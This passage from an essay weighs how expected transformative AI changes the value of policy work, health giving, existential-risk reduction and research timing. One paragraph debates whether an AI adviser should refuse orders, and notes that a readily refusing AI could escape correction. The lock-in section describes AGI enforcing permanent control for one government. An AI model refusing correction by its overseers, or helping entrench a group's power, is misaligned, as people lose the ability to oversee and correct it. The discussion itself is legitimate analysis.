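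Once one side has won, it has no selfish reason to keep its promise. So the two countries would need a way to enforce the agreement, and the best methods might not exist until AI is much more advanced. They could start on inspections and shared technical standards now, while both still want the deal.

Something similar applies within a country. Nearly all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to take over the government. As it becomes clearer who will gain power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits on that power.

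### When and for whom AI advice becomes available

People can also work now to get useful help from AI sooner. In the earlier exchange with Ord, Cotton-Barratt suggested making timely AI help more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose collecting good data on important problems and preparing well-defined questions, so that AI can start on those problems sooner.

Getting help a few months earlier is most valuable if it would otherwise arrive just too late. Suppose help will come within the two years after a crucial decision, with every month equally likely. Bringing it forward by three months gives a 12.5% chance that it comes in time. If the decision is important enough, that chance could justify a lot of work. But if a project also helps AI companies build dangerous systems sooner, it may do more harm than good.

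Governments may lack access to AI that already exists. In 2025, MacAskill told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he expected governments to adopt AI advice much more slowly than companies, partly because of rules on data privacy and procurement. Officials could start changing those rules now. Officials may also distrust or ignore good advice, just as politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty. People who have used AI tools for years, and know when the tools go wrong, may be better at judging what to trust.

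The AI's character also matters. An AI adviser could flatter a politician and help him pursue his own interests, or it could point out weaknesses in his plans and refuse to help him abuse his office. Developers have to choose how it should behave in difficult cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI that must obey both the US Constitution and the president. Its developers must decide how sure it needs to be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

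In a later interview with Wiblin, MacAskill contrasted an AI that is just a tool, like a hammer, with one that has its own goals and helps people only when it wants to. He thinks the interesting debate is about where AI should fall between these extremes. Refusing illegitimate orders could make a coup harder, but an AI that refuses too readily could leave people unable to correct it. The choice matters a lot, though it is less clear which direction would be better.

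Another open choice is who gets AI advice. If only the heads of AI companies have access to superintelligence, everyone else will find it hard to hold them to account. Wider access would spread power but could also spread knowledge of how to make weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like many people to have access to AI advice, with restrictions on the most dangerous knowledge.

### How an early decision could last

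Decisions made now would matter most if AI led to lock-in, where some feature of the world becomes very hard to change. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was uncertain before then but only a few possibilities remain likely afterwards. So a society can keep changing within narrow limits and still be locked in.

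MacAskill explains their mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that one government dominates the world after the arrival of AGI and wants to preserve its constitution forever. It would have to do four things:

- align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it
- give the AGI enough power to do so, for example by building police and military AIs that obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building disloyal ones
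- store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all
- reload the original from time to time to check that newer systems still have the same goal.

Constitutions usually change because judges die, their successors interpret the words differently, or officials stop enforcing them. An AGI enforcing a constitution could avoid all three problems. MacAskill says consulting it would be like asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could inspect the other's AI systems and understand their goals.

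Other technologies could make change rarer. Leaders might live indefinitely, choose the values of the people and AIs who come after them, or alter their own minds so that they never lose a belief. Once scientists have made nearly every possible discovery, new inventions will no longer upset the balance of power. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first groups to settle them might keep them indefinitely.

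The decisive moment could come before any of these technologies exists. MacAskill describes a world government that can hold power for only ten years, but uses them to secure another 20 years, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10% chance of losing power at each stage, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which add up to 10,230 years. If the risk stays at 10%, it will still fall eventually. But if the government gets better at holding power, so that the risk halves at each stage (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), it has about an 81% chance of never falling.

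MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so this would narrow the typical spread of possible outcomes by about 18%. The estimate is his own judgement, and even if it is right, it doesn't measure how much anyone can influence which outcomes remain, because a future can become settled through events nobody controls.

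### Doubts about persistence

The usual objection is that later events will overwhelm the effects of our actions. Most empires, laws and ideologies have disappeared, even though their founders often wanted them to last forever. MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't mean constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always stops in one slot.

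The comparison shows that history could stabilize, but not that it will do so soon. The case for lock-in this century requires AGI, a reliable way to give it lasting goals, and people who want permanent control and can defeat everyone who opposes them. Many politicians would like to hold on to power, so the desire for permanent control isn't rare. Giving AGI lasting goals is more doubtful, because an AGI can enforce a constitution for centuries only if someone has solved alignment well enough to keep its goal from changing.

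Holden Karnofsky argues that this century could be the most important ever, but he also has doubts about lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes), he names it as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Some people who expect the effects of most actions to fade over time make an exception for human extinction. MacAskill argues that this exception doesn't justify work to prevent an AI takeover, because AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. To prefer a human civilisation, we have to judge that it would be better in the long run. Anyone who makes that judgement can't reject work on other lasting differences, such as who controls superintelligence, merely because the far future is hard to evaluate.

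It can also be hard to know which outcome is better. Suppose a campaigner has probability c of pushing a decision in the right direction, and a push in the wrong direction does as much harm as a push in the right direction does good. The expected value of her influence is then 2c − 1 times what it would be if she were certain to be right. If c is 90%, she keeps 80% of the value. At 60% she keeps 20%, and at 50% she keeps none. Lock-in makes mistakes more harmful because their effects last longer.

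MacAskill suggests that the framers of the American constitution could have a very long-lasting influence if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal values into AI-run institutions. But the original text also protected slavery, and Madison owned slaves. If an AGI had enforced the text exactly as he understood it, abolition would have been much harder. People today may be making mistakes that are just as serious.

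Because AI may carry today's decisions forward, there is good reason to prefer ones that people can correct. If a campaigner is 60% sure now but will be 80% sure in ten years, the same influence will be three times as valuable then, as long as the decision is still open. A law could have an expiry date, and a treaty could require a review. But temporary measures can become permanent. A government might introduce mass surveillance to stop terrorists from using AI to make weapons, then use that surveillance to stay in power.

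### The hinge of history debate

If lock-in is likely this century, people alive today may be among the most influential who will ever live. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the "hinge of history". *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) argues that this is quite unlikely.

William MacAskill defined the influence of a time as the expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. This matters to donors because invested money can grow. At a real return of 5% a year, it would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Even if it grew only one percentage point faster than the world economy, its share of the economy would be seven times as large over the same period. Someone who cares equally about all generations should therefore usually invest, unless the present offers exceptionally good opportunities.

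MacAskill then asked how likely we are to be among the most influential people, before looking at any evidence. If a trillion trillion people will live in the future, and we could have been any of them, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion future people, the chance is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, we would need evidence that multiplies the odds by about 10 million. By comparison, a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 3.

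MacAskill thought it more likely that our reasoning has gone wrong. People notice the importance of their own time more easily than that of other times. He cites Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin, who urged his ruler to conquer the other states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was partly right. Qin unified China in 221 BC, and although its dynasty fell after about 15 years, its form of government lasted, with emperors ruling for most of the next two thousand years.

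MacAskill also argued that influence has grown over time and will probably continue to grow. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing about most threats to humanity and considered slavery natural. We would rather he had saved money for us than spent it on his own idea of doing good, and people in future centuries may feel the same about us.

He did accept that our time is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, and the economy is growing far faster than it could keep growing forever. If it grew 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10¹⁹ times today's entire economy. But he thought these facts set apart the next few thousand years as a whole, rather than the lifetimes of people alive now.

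Mogensen (2022) criticized both of MacAskill's arguments in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*. Parfit thought our time was important because humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's calculation assumes that humanity survives and has an enormous number of descendants. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, we have a one in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on, so the overall probability is at least one in 77,000. To raise this to one in ten, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 8,600. That is still a lot, but over a thousand times less than MacAskill's 10 million.

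Mogensen also thought the line between spending and investing was unclear. If investing means using resources for the sake of the distant future, nearly everything MacAskill considers most valuable is an investment. MacAskill's question of whether to spend or invest then has little meaning for people who care mainly about the distant future.

MacAskill has since changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours that he had informally compared forecasts that assume long-term trends will continue with forecasts that look at the causes behind them. He thinks the second kind did better on the COVID-19 pandemic, solar power and AI. He also pointed out that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five to ten years are unusually likely to bring AGI.

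He admits that his comparison isn't a careful test, and he may remember the successes more easily than the failures. He also said that superforecasters don't share many of his views. The argument about investment is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's record, but it mainly concerns when AGI will arrive. Even if progress towards AGI is fast, people could still have a long time afterwards to change their decisions.

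Most choices don't require settling the debate. A donor needs to compare what her money can do now with what it could do later, and for a particular decision this can be fairly simple. If governments agree on rules in 2027, money she saves until 2040 can't influence that agreement. It could still help change the rules later, so she should also consider how long they are likely to last.

### Four windows in late 2026

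The expected date for new space agreements now looks roughly right, but the agreements may be weaker than MacAskill and Moorhouse expected. A United Nations working group is drafting principles for mining and using resources in space. It published its *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) and has since revised it. According to a transcript of the *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026), the group planned to circulate a consolidated draft by early September and hold up to six meetings, starting on 24 September. It aims to reach consensus by 2027.

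The UN space office's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* will lead to recommendations, whereas the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is binding. In the draft, the chair and vice-chair say there appears to be a common understanding of the fundamental concepts, but only "in general terms". The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan already have laws that let companies own what they extract. If companies start mining before countries agree on details, those laws may set the precedent in practice.

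Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that one country or company could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority by using unclaimed resources in the solar system, which could supply perhaps a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun. For about 60 years, the Outer Space Treaty has forbidden countries to claim territory in space, but they have had little to gain from doing so. The treaty's survival is therefore weak evidence that new principles would stop a country or company that had much to gain from breaking them.

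There also still seems to be time to shape the rules on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN since 2014 but had not agreed on a binding treaty by the end of 2025. They gave a group of experts until a review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. The group has to reach consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Meanwhile, armies are setting precedents through the weapons they buy and use. The stakes may be high, but a donor who funds work on the treaty would probably change the chance of success only slightly.

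Published rules for AI character are much easier to change, because a company can revise its own without a treaty or a vote. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. The rules are therefore easier to influence now, but someone else can also undo the change more easily later.

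The first laws on frontier AI, the most capable models, are in between. California passed one in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York followed in December with a law that its governor had negotiated to bring closer to California's. So an early law can shape others even if legislators later rewrite it. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 but postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI before they took effect. Its separate duties for general-purpose models started to apply in August 2025. American federal rules can change even faster, as happened when the DNA screening requirement was reversed and replaced.

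Work on a frequently rewritten rule can be worth more than work on a durable one. Suppose a researcher can spend a year on either the space principles or a company's rules for AI character, and a better version of either is worth 10 units a year. Her work on the space principles raises the chance of a better version by 0.1 percentage points, and the difference lasts 60 years, so it is worth 0.6 units. Her work on AI character raises the chance by 3 points, but the company rewrites its rules every year. If a change never survives a rewrite, her work is worth 0.3 units. If a change has a 50% chance of surviving each rewrite, it lasts two years on average and her work is worth 0.6 units. At 80%, it lasts five years on average and her work is worth 1.5 units. OpenAI and Anthropic have published earlier versions of their rules, so she could estimate the chance of survival by checking how much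 of the old text remains.

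## Is it worth more to save lives and prevent catastrophes before transformative AI arrives?

A law or treaty gains value from AI if its effects last a long time, whereas much health work is attractive because it does most of its good within a few years. Bed nets, for example, last about three years, so AI will do little to reduce their value unless it arrives very soon. A new medical school might need fifteen years before its graduates treat many patients, and by then AI may diagnose better than they do.

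### How health funders allow for AI

GiveWell, which recommends health charities to donors, already values benefits less the later they arrive. An internal note (GiveWell, 2020) sets the discount rate at 4% a year. Of that, 1.4 percentage points account for the yearly chance that an upheaval, such as a catastrophe, political instability or a major economic change, prevents the expected benefits. The note doesn't mention AI. The rate applies mainly to the higher incomes that healthier children earn as adults, because GiveWell doesn't discount deaths prevented.

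*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argues that 1.4% is too low. It starts from a 2022 estimate by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, equivalent to 3.8% a year. Raising the overall discount rate to 7% to allow for AI would cut the value of deworming by about 45%. Deworming treats children for parasitic worms in the hope that they will earn more as adults.

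The next table applies several yearly rates to the nets and the medical school, on the harsh assumption that an upheaval eliminates every benefit that hasn't yet arrived. The 2.1% rate is roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts' forecasts imply for AGI by 2050, and the 13% rate corresponds to an even chance within five years.

| Yearly chance of losing all later benefits | Share of a net's protection that remains | Share of the school's benefits in year 15 that remains |
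|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 97% | 81% |
| 2.1% | 96% | 73% |
| 3.8% | 93% | 56% |
| 13% | 76% | 12% |

A commenter on the critique replied that AI could take years to affect the poorest countries, even after it transforms rich ones. If so, the discount rate for a project in rural Malawi should be the chance that AI changes life there in a given year, which is lower than the chance that AI arrives that year.

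Later reviews have done little to settle the number. In *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, Rethink Priorities spent less time on the allowance for upheaval than on other parts of the rate. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026), a public assessment commissioned by The Unjournal, recommends 4.3% overall and notes enormous uncertainty. For slow projects, the difference between 4% and 4.3% matters far less than the choice of AI timeline.

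Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has taken a different approach by calling for proposals on how global health work should prepare for transformative AI. Mousa, the program officer who wrote the call, says health philanthropy has usually assumed that the future will resemble the past. If AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, the main obstacle will shift from discovering treatments to approving and distributing them. Trial sites and regulatory agencies in poor countries take a long time to build, so funders may need to start before the new drugs exist. AI could make this work more valuable, unlike much of the research that the sites and agencies would support. Mousa doesn't give probabilities for her scenarios. The call is for new projects, so it doesn't show how Coefficient Giving values its existing health grants.

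Tristan Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* models the choice between fast projects, such as pain relief, and slow ones, such as better schooling. In one example, the best fast project does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much in the long run. If the slow project provides 1 unit of good in its first year and its benefits fade by 5% a year, it provides 20 units in total, while the fast project provides 5, all in the first year. The fast project is then better if the yearly chance that AI ends the benefits exceeds about 16%, which is equivalent to an even chance within four years.

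Cook also assumes diminishing returns, so his model divides the money between the two kinds of project and moves more of it to fast ones as timelines shorten. He suggests that funders prepare to spend quickly in case they get a year's warning of AGI. A commenter imagined much cheaper nets that last only one year, which would be a poor purchase today. Another thought it would be close to parody for a funder who expected AGI so soon to buy fast relief instead of preparing for AGI. This objection is that preparing for AGI is more important than fast relief, which matters little to a funder who can only work on health.

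### What a dollar is worth as incomes rise

AI could make late donations less valuable by making their recipients richer. Economists often assume that a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of her income, so the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her income. Under that assumption, a dollar given to a woman who lives on $500 a year does ten times as much good as a dollar given to her after her income has risen to $5,000.

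*How does AI progress affect other EA cause areas?* notes that faster growth could lower the value of reducing poverty, and this is one reason why. GiveWell assumes that an extra dollar loses value faster as people get richer than a logarithmic model implies. Its note uses a parameter of 1.59, compared with 1 for the logarithm, so a dollar before people become ten times richer is worth 10^1.59, or about 39, dollars afterward.

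Projects that raise earnings by a percentage, such as deworming, lose much less value as incomes grow than cash transfers do. A 10% raise is $50 on an income of $500 and $500 on an income of $5,000, and both are worth the same if value is logarithmic in income. With GiveWell's parameter, the raise keeps about a quarter of its value after a tenfold rise in income. So growth alone is a weaker reason to stop funding deworming in the future than to stop handing out cash.

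A donor who waits can also earn a return. At 5% a year, a dollar grows to $1.63 in ten years. Under logarithmic utility, giving now and waiting are equally good if the recipient's income has a 43% chance of rising tenfold by then and otherwise stays the same. If the chance is lower, waiting is better. This calculation leaves out the harm that poverty does in the meantime, which can compound, as when a child misses school at eight and can't easily make it up at eighteen.

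The calculation changes again if an AI boom also multiplies the donor's savings. If her savings and the recipient's income both grow tenfold, she will have ten dollars for every dollar she saved, but each will do a tenth as much good, so she gains nothing by waiting. If her savings grow tenfold and the recipient stays poor, her donation will do ten times as much good if she waits. The benefit of waiting therefore depends on the recipient's own income rather than the world's average.

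Poor countries might not share in the growth. Mousa warns that AI could bring factories back to rich countries and automate the remote services that poor countries now export. If the woman's income fell by a fifth, a later dollar would be worth 25% more to her.

In *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines?*, a donor argues for giving quickly because nobody will be able to help in 2040 if superintelligence goes horribly, and few will need help if it goes wonderfully. A reply describes a third possibility, in which AI replaces most human labour and wealth depends on who owned capital beforehand. This outcome seems likely enough to make the donor's argument incomplete. Still, donors who give now know the need exists, and they don't have to guess who will hold the money later or how they will use it.

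### Longer lives for children saved now

Better medicine could raise the value of a life saved today, even though growth may lower the value of money that arrives later. The economist Tyler Cowen made a modest version of this argument in the Taipei Times (2024). If AI leads to medicines that add ten years to people's lives some decades from now, it becomes more important to prevent childhood harms that are hard to reverse, such as lead poisoning and malnutrition. Reversible problems become less urgent. If fixing one costs $10 billion today and $5 billion in ten years, waiting is equivalent to earning 7.2% a year on the money, though people have to live with the problem until then.

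Death is the least reversible harm. In *Cleo Nardo's Quick takes*, Nardo concludes that the prospect of superintelligence should lead donors to favour saving lives over raising incomes. Nardo compares spending $5,000 to save a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria with giving $1,000 to each of five families in Kenya. Nardo measures the benefit to each person as the increase in the logarithm of their lifetime welfare, which is the sum of how well they live each year.

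Without superintelligence, people live 80 years at 1 unit a year. The child's total rises from 5 to 80, a benefit of ln(80/5), or 2.77. The cash doubles the welfare of ten adults for life, which gives ten times ln 2, or 6.93. If superintelligence arrives in fifty years and goes well, people live 1,000 years and enjoy 1,000 units a year after it arrives. The child's benefit rises to 12.15, while the cash adds almost nothing to lives that have become so long and rich. (Nardo invented the figures.)

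| Chance that people get these long lives | Saving one child | Cash for ten adults |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.77 | 6.93 |
| 5.5% | 3.29 | 6.55 |
| 50% | 7.46 | 3.47 |

The two are equal at about 26%. But the cash figures are probably too high, because one year's salary is unlikely to double a family's welfare for life. If it did so for only ten years, saving the child would be better even without AI, because the ten adults' benefit would be about 1.2.

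The length of life in the example isn't absurd if medicine can stop ageing. Coey (2026) points out that people would live more than 1,000 years on average if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The harder question is whether such medicine would reach this child, and several things have to go right first:

- she survives long enough, which might have an 85% chance
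- AI capable of the necessary research arrives in her lifetime (60%)
- no catastrophe prevents her from benefiting (90%)
- the research succeeds in extending life this far (30%)
- the treatment reaches her while it can still help (40%).

These illustrative figures multiply to about 5.5%. In Nardo's model, that raises the value of saving her by 19%, a meaningful increase but far too small to reverse the original comparison with cash.

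Both the first and last figures are open to doubt. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* focuses on survival to age five. It acknowledges that the children GiveWell's charities save may have lower life expectancy afterwards, though it expects some benefits to last. Coey suggests that AI might make radical life extension possible only "at considerable expense". A child in rural Zambia could then wait decades longer for it than a child in Zurich, as many people waited for HIV drugs. A funder who improved distribution enough to raise the last figure from 40% to 80% would double the Zambian child's chance of a very long life.

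The result also depends on how one values extra years. If value rises with the logarithm of years lived, the 920 years between 80 and 1,000 add slightly less than the 75 years between 5 and 80. If every year counts equally, even a 5.5% chance of 920 extra years adds 51 expected years to the 75 she would otherwise gain, which increases the value of saving her by two-thirds. If she had a 40% chance of receiving Cowen's extra ten years, they would add four expected years, a smaller gain that depends on much less optimistic assumptions.

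GiveWell also raises a moral problem with valuing children by their life expectancy, which is that children in deprived places would count for less. Adjusting life expectancy for AI-driven medicine could make this worse, since rich children would probably get the treatments first. A donor can avoid the problem by giving every child's life the same weight, but then AI-driven medicine gives her no reason to choose one life-saving charity over another.

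AI could also shorten the child's life. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, a 10% chance that it brings the long lives in Nardo's example, and a 10% chance that it changes little. If AI arrives in fifty years, saving the child is worth about 3.4 on Nardo's scale, still more than the 2.77 without AI, because she lives for decades before any catastrophe. If AI arrives in ten years, saving her is worth about 2.4, less than without AI.

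*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, emphasises that aligned superintelligence could restore ageing bodies to youthful health. A reply to Bostrom warns that AI could also produce outcomes worse than death, such as inescapable servitude for large numbers of people, in which case a very long life would be a harm. For most health donors, the possibility of a longer future is a reasonable extra reason to save lives, but it is too uncertain to justify the decision by itself.

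### Preventing catastrophe when the risk stays constant

Nuclear war or an asteroid strike raises the same question about what comes afterwards, but for everyone at once. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a simple model from Ord to dispute the common assumption that reducing existential risk is more valuable when the world is more dangerous.

Suppose each century of human existence has value v, humanity has a constant chance r of extinction in every century, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

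v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If humanity is certain to survive this century, the future is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is therefore

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The risk r cancels out because, when r is higher, the same proportional cut removes more risk but protects a shorter expected future. If r is 20%, a 1% cut raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.01v. If r is 2%, the same cut raises the chance by 0.02 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again 0.01v.

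The project is worth at most v, even if it eliminates this century's risk. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth more in a safer world, at 0.5v when r is 2% compared with 0.05v when r is 20%.

Thorstad relaxes the assumptions and finds that the gain usually stays modest when risk is high. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number (v for the first, 2v for the second, 3v for the third), cutting this century's risk by 1% is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% per century. If every century is instead worth v, a project that cuts the risk by 10% in all of them is worth only five-ninths of v.

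### If the AI transition makes the world safer

Reducing today's risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils hypothesis" for the view that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Suppose risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it, because the AI transition makes the world safer. Survival is then worth v for this century plus 999v for the later ones, or 1,000v in total. A 1% cut in this century's risk still adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival, but it is worth 0.002 × 1,000v, or 2v, which is 200 times the 0.01v it was worth before.

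The project and this century's risk haven't changed, so the whole increase comes from the assumption that risk will fall afterwards. The next table shows the value of a 1% cut for different lengths of the dangerous period and different levels of risk after it.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 0.01v | 0.01v | 0.01v | 0.01v |
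| 1% | 0.20v | 0.16v | 0.09v | 0.04v |
| 0.1% | 2.0v | 1.6v | 0.83v | 0.28v |

Preventing a catastrophe now is worth less if the dangerous period is longer, because humanity will probably not survive the rest of it. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for her to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

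Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far. People who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Some of them, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad says they haven't explained how this could reduce risk by the enormous factor they need. Uniting the world's countries, for example, would give each government a reason to protect everyone instead of only its own citizens. But China and India each have more than 15% of the world's people, so unity would make safety less than seven times as important to their leaders. Even for a country with 5% of the world's people, the factor would be only twenty, far short of what the argument needs.

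Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that people should spend a larger share of their income on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the feared risks come from technology. Some safety technology is dangerous too. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it.

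Existential risk might also fall because of AI. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) says only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak, and the later paper leaves the AI argument aside. Bostrom thinks aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid war and counter new biological weapons. AI-enforced treaties, like those in the lock-in scenarios, could make such protection last. But AI could also produce new weapons faster than anyone can control them, or leave rival powers as hostile as before.

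The fall in risk can matter even if it is uncertain. In a discussion of *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a commenter objects that Thorstad pays too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right. If there is a 5% chance that risk drops to 0.1% and a 95% chance that it stays at 20%, the 1% cut is worth about 0.11v, eleven times the original figure. This is a fair objection to dismissing the hypothesis, but it also shows how much the answer can depend on an outcome that someone considers unlikely. A 1% chance that risk falls to 0.001% would add 2v by itself.

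### What this means for nuclear risk

Ord estimated the existential risk from nuclear weapons at 1 in 1,000 over a century. If total existential risk stays at 20% per century, removing that nuclear risk is worth 0.001 × 5v, or 0.005v, where v is the value of one century. If total risk falls to 0.1% per century afterwards, removing the nuclear risk is worth about 1v.

We can compare these amounts with the benefits of bed nets by converting them to life-years. With 8 billion people alive, a century of human existence contains about 800 billion life-years. A campaign that removed a thousandth of the nuclear risk would gain 4 million expected life-years if the risk is constant, or 800 million if it falls. Saving a young child with bed nets gains perhaps 70 life-years and costs $5,000, according to Nardo. At that rate, the campaign would be a better use of money than nets if it cost less than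 about $290 million with constant risk, or less than about $57 billion with falling risk.

Preventing nuclear war also saves people alive today. Suppose there is a 20% chance this century of a war that kills 500 million people without threatening humanity's survival. Removing a thousandth of that risk saves 100,000 lives in expectation. If the victims would have lived another 40 years on average, that adds 4 million life-years, as much as the gain from preventing extinction under constant risk. A donor who rejects the time of perils can therefore still have good reason to fund the campaign.

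Early AI has two opposite effects on the value of preventing catastrophes. If the safe period begins in ten years instead of a hundred, humanity has a much shorter period of danger to survive. But if nuclear risk is spread evenly over the century, only about a tenth of it falls within those ten years. Removing that tenth is worth about 0.1v, compared with 1v for removing a whole century's risk before a later transition.

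A project's value also depends on how quickly it works. Negotiating large cuts in nuclear arsenals could take more than ten years. In the discussion of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a commenter who expects AI to make nuclear conflict more likely would shift from such slow work to reducing the chance that AI systems or AI-related tensions cause a war, and to improving people's ability to survive one. Similar reasoning applies to biosecurity, where AI may increase the danger before it provides a defence.

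### When AI itself is the greater danger

The figure of 1v for removing nuclear risk counts the whole reduction in risk as extra survival. But people who avoid a nuclear war still have to survive the AI transition, so this figure should also be discounted by d, the probability of an AI catastrophe after the nuclear danger has passed. Preventing nuclear extinction is worth 0.9v if d is 10% and 0.1v if d is 90%.

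Rethink Priorities has studied this effect of background risk, the chance that some other catastrophe will destroy what a project saves. A version of it also appears in the constant-risk model. Removing 0.1 percentage points of nuclear risk is worth 0.05v if total risk is 2% per century, but only 0.005v if AI and other dangers bring the total to 20%. The value depends on total risk, Thorstad's r, because a nuclear project removes a fixed amount of risk. The r would cancel out only if the project cut total risk by a fixed fraction.

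The effect also works in reverse, but on Ord's figures it is a hundred times weaker. This favours work on AI, though the 10% discount implied by his estimate of AI risk is small compared with likely differences in cost and in the chance of success.

Someone who puts d at 90% has a stronger reason to change her approach. For her, preventing nuclear war loses most of its long-term value, but it still saves lives before the AI transition, much as bed nets do. She should prefer nuclear work that reduces the danger within a few years, and compare its cost per life saved with that of health charities.

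Some work to reduce nuclear risk might also reduce the risk from AI. American and Chinese leaders could use a crisis hotline in an AI emergency, and trust built through arms inspections might help them agree on limits for AI. If risk falls to 0.1% after the transition, a hotline that cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points would be worth about 0.1v, a tenth as much as removing a century of nuclear risk.

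## Which research and training should be done now rather than left to later AI?

A crisis hotline helps only if governments set it up before the crisis. Researchers often have more freedom over when they tackle a question, and their choice can greatly change the value of the work. Toby Ord wrote about this question of timing in 2014, before AI could do much research itself. He focused on existential risk, but most of his reasons for working early or late apply in any field.

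His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe, then learn that another danger matters more, or that the companies would have done the research anyway.

Other effects favour starting early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner, which Ord calls course setting, saves more effort. A person who trains early has more years to use her skills (self-improvement), and one who recruits early gives the group more time to grow. Some work also has serial depth, meaning that each stage must wait for the one before it, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

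He roughly estimated that specific research done immediately might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He therefore wanted more recruitment, training and direction setting over the next decade, and an increase in specific research after that. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or persuades academics to take it seriously.

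### Training and recruitment when time is short

Ord relied on a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then about 25 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI is 2050, which is nearly as far away now as 2040 was then. But *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites a median of mid-2030 for superintelligence from the AI Futures Project's model, which is less than four years away.

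The table shows how much this matters if a movement grows by 20% a year and AI takes over the work at the end of the period.

| Years left | Later hours from one hour of recruiting now | Rise in productivity that repays two years of training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 25% |
| 25 | 95 | 9% |

Ord thought an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred later hours, which fits the last row. With four years left, that hour produces two later hours. Training also becomes harder to justify, because someone who studies for two of the four years has to be twice as productive afterwards to break even.

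Even the 95 hours may be worth less than they seem, because each later hour will have a much lower marginal value if the rest of the field also grows 95-fold. There is also little evidence of how much recruitment and training programmes achieve. An audit of 17 programmes that train people for AI safety found that none had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. The programmes that discussed their impact relied on participants' own accounts.

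Money and political influence are less likely to be wasted when we can't foresee which problems will matter, because people can decide later where to direct them. Recruits with general skills are somewhat flexible in the same way. A course on one technique for today's AI models lacks that flexibility, and it may also finish too late if advanced AI arrives soon.

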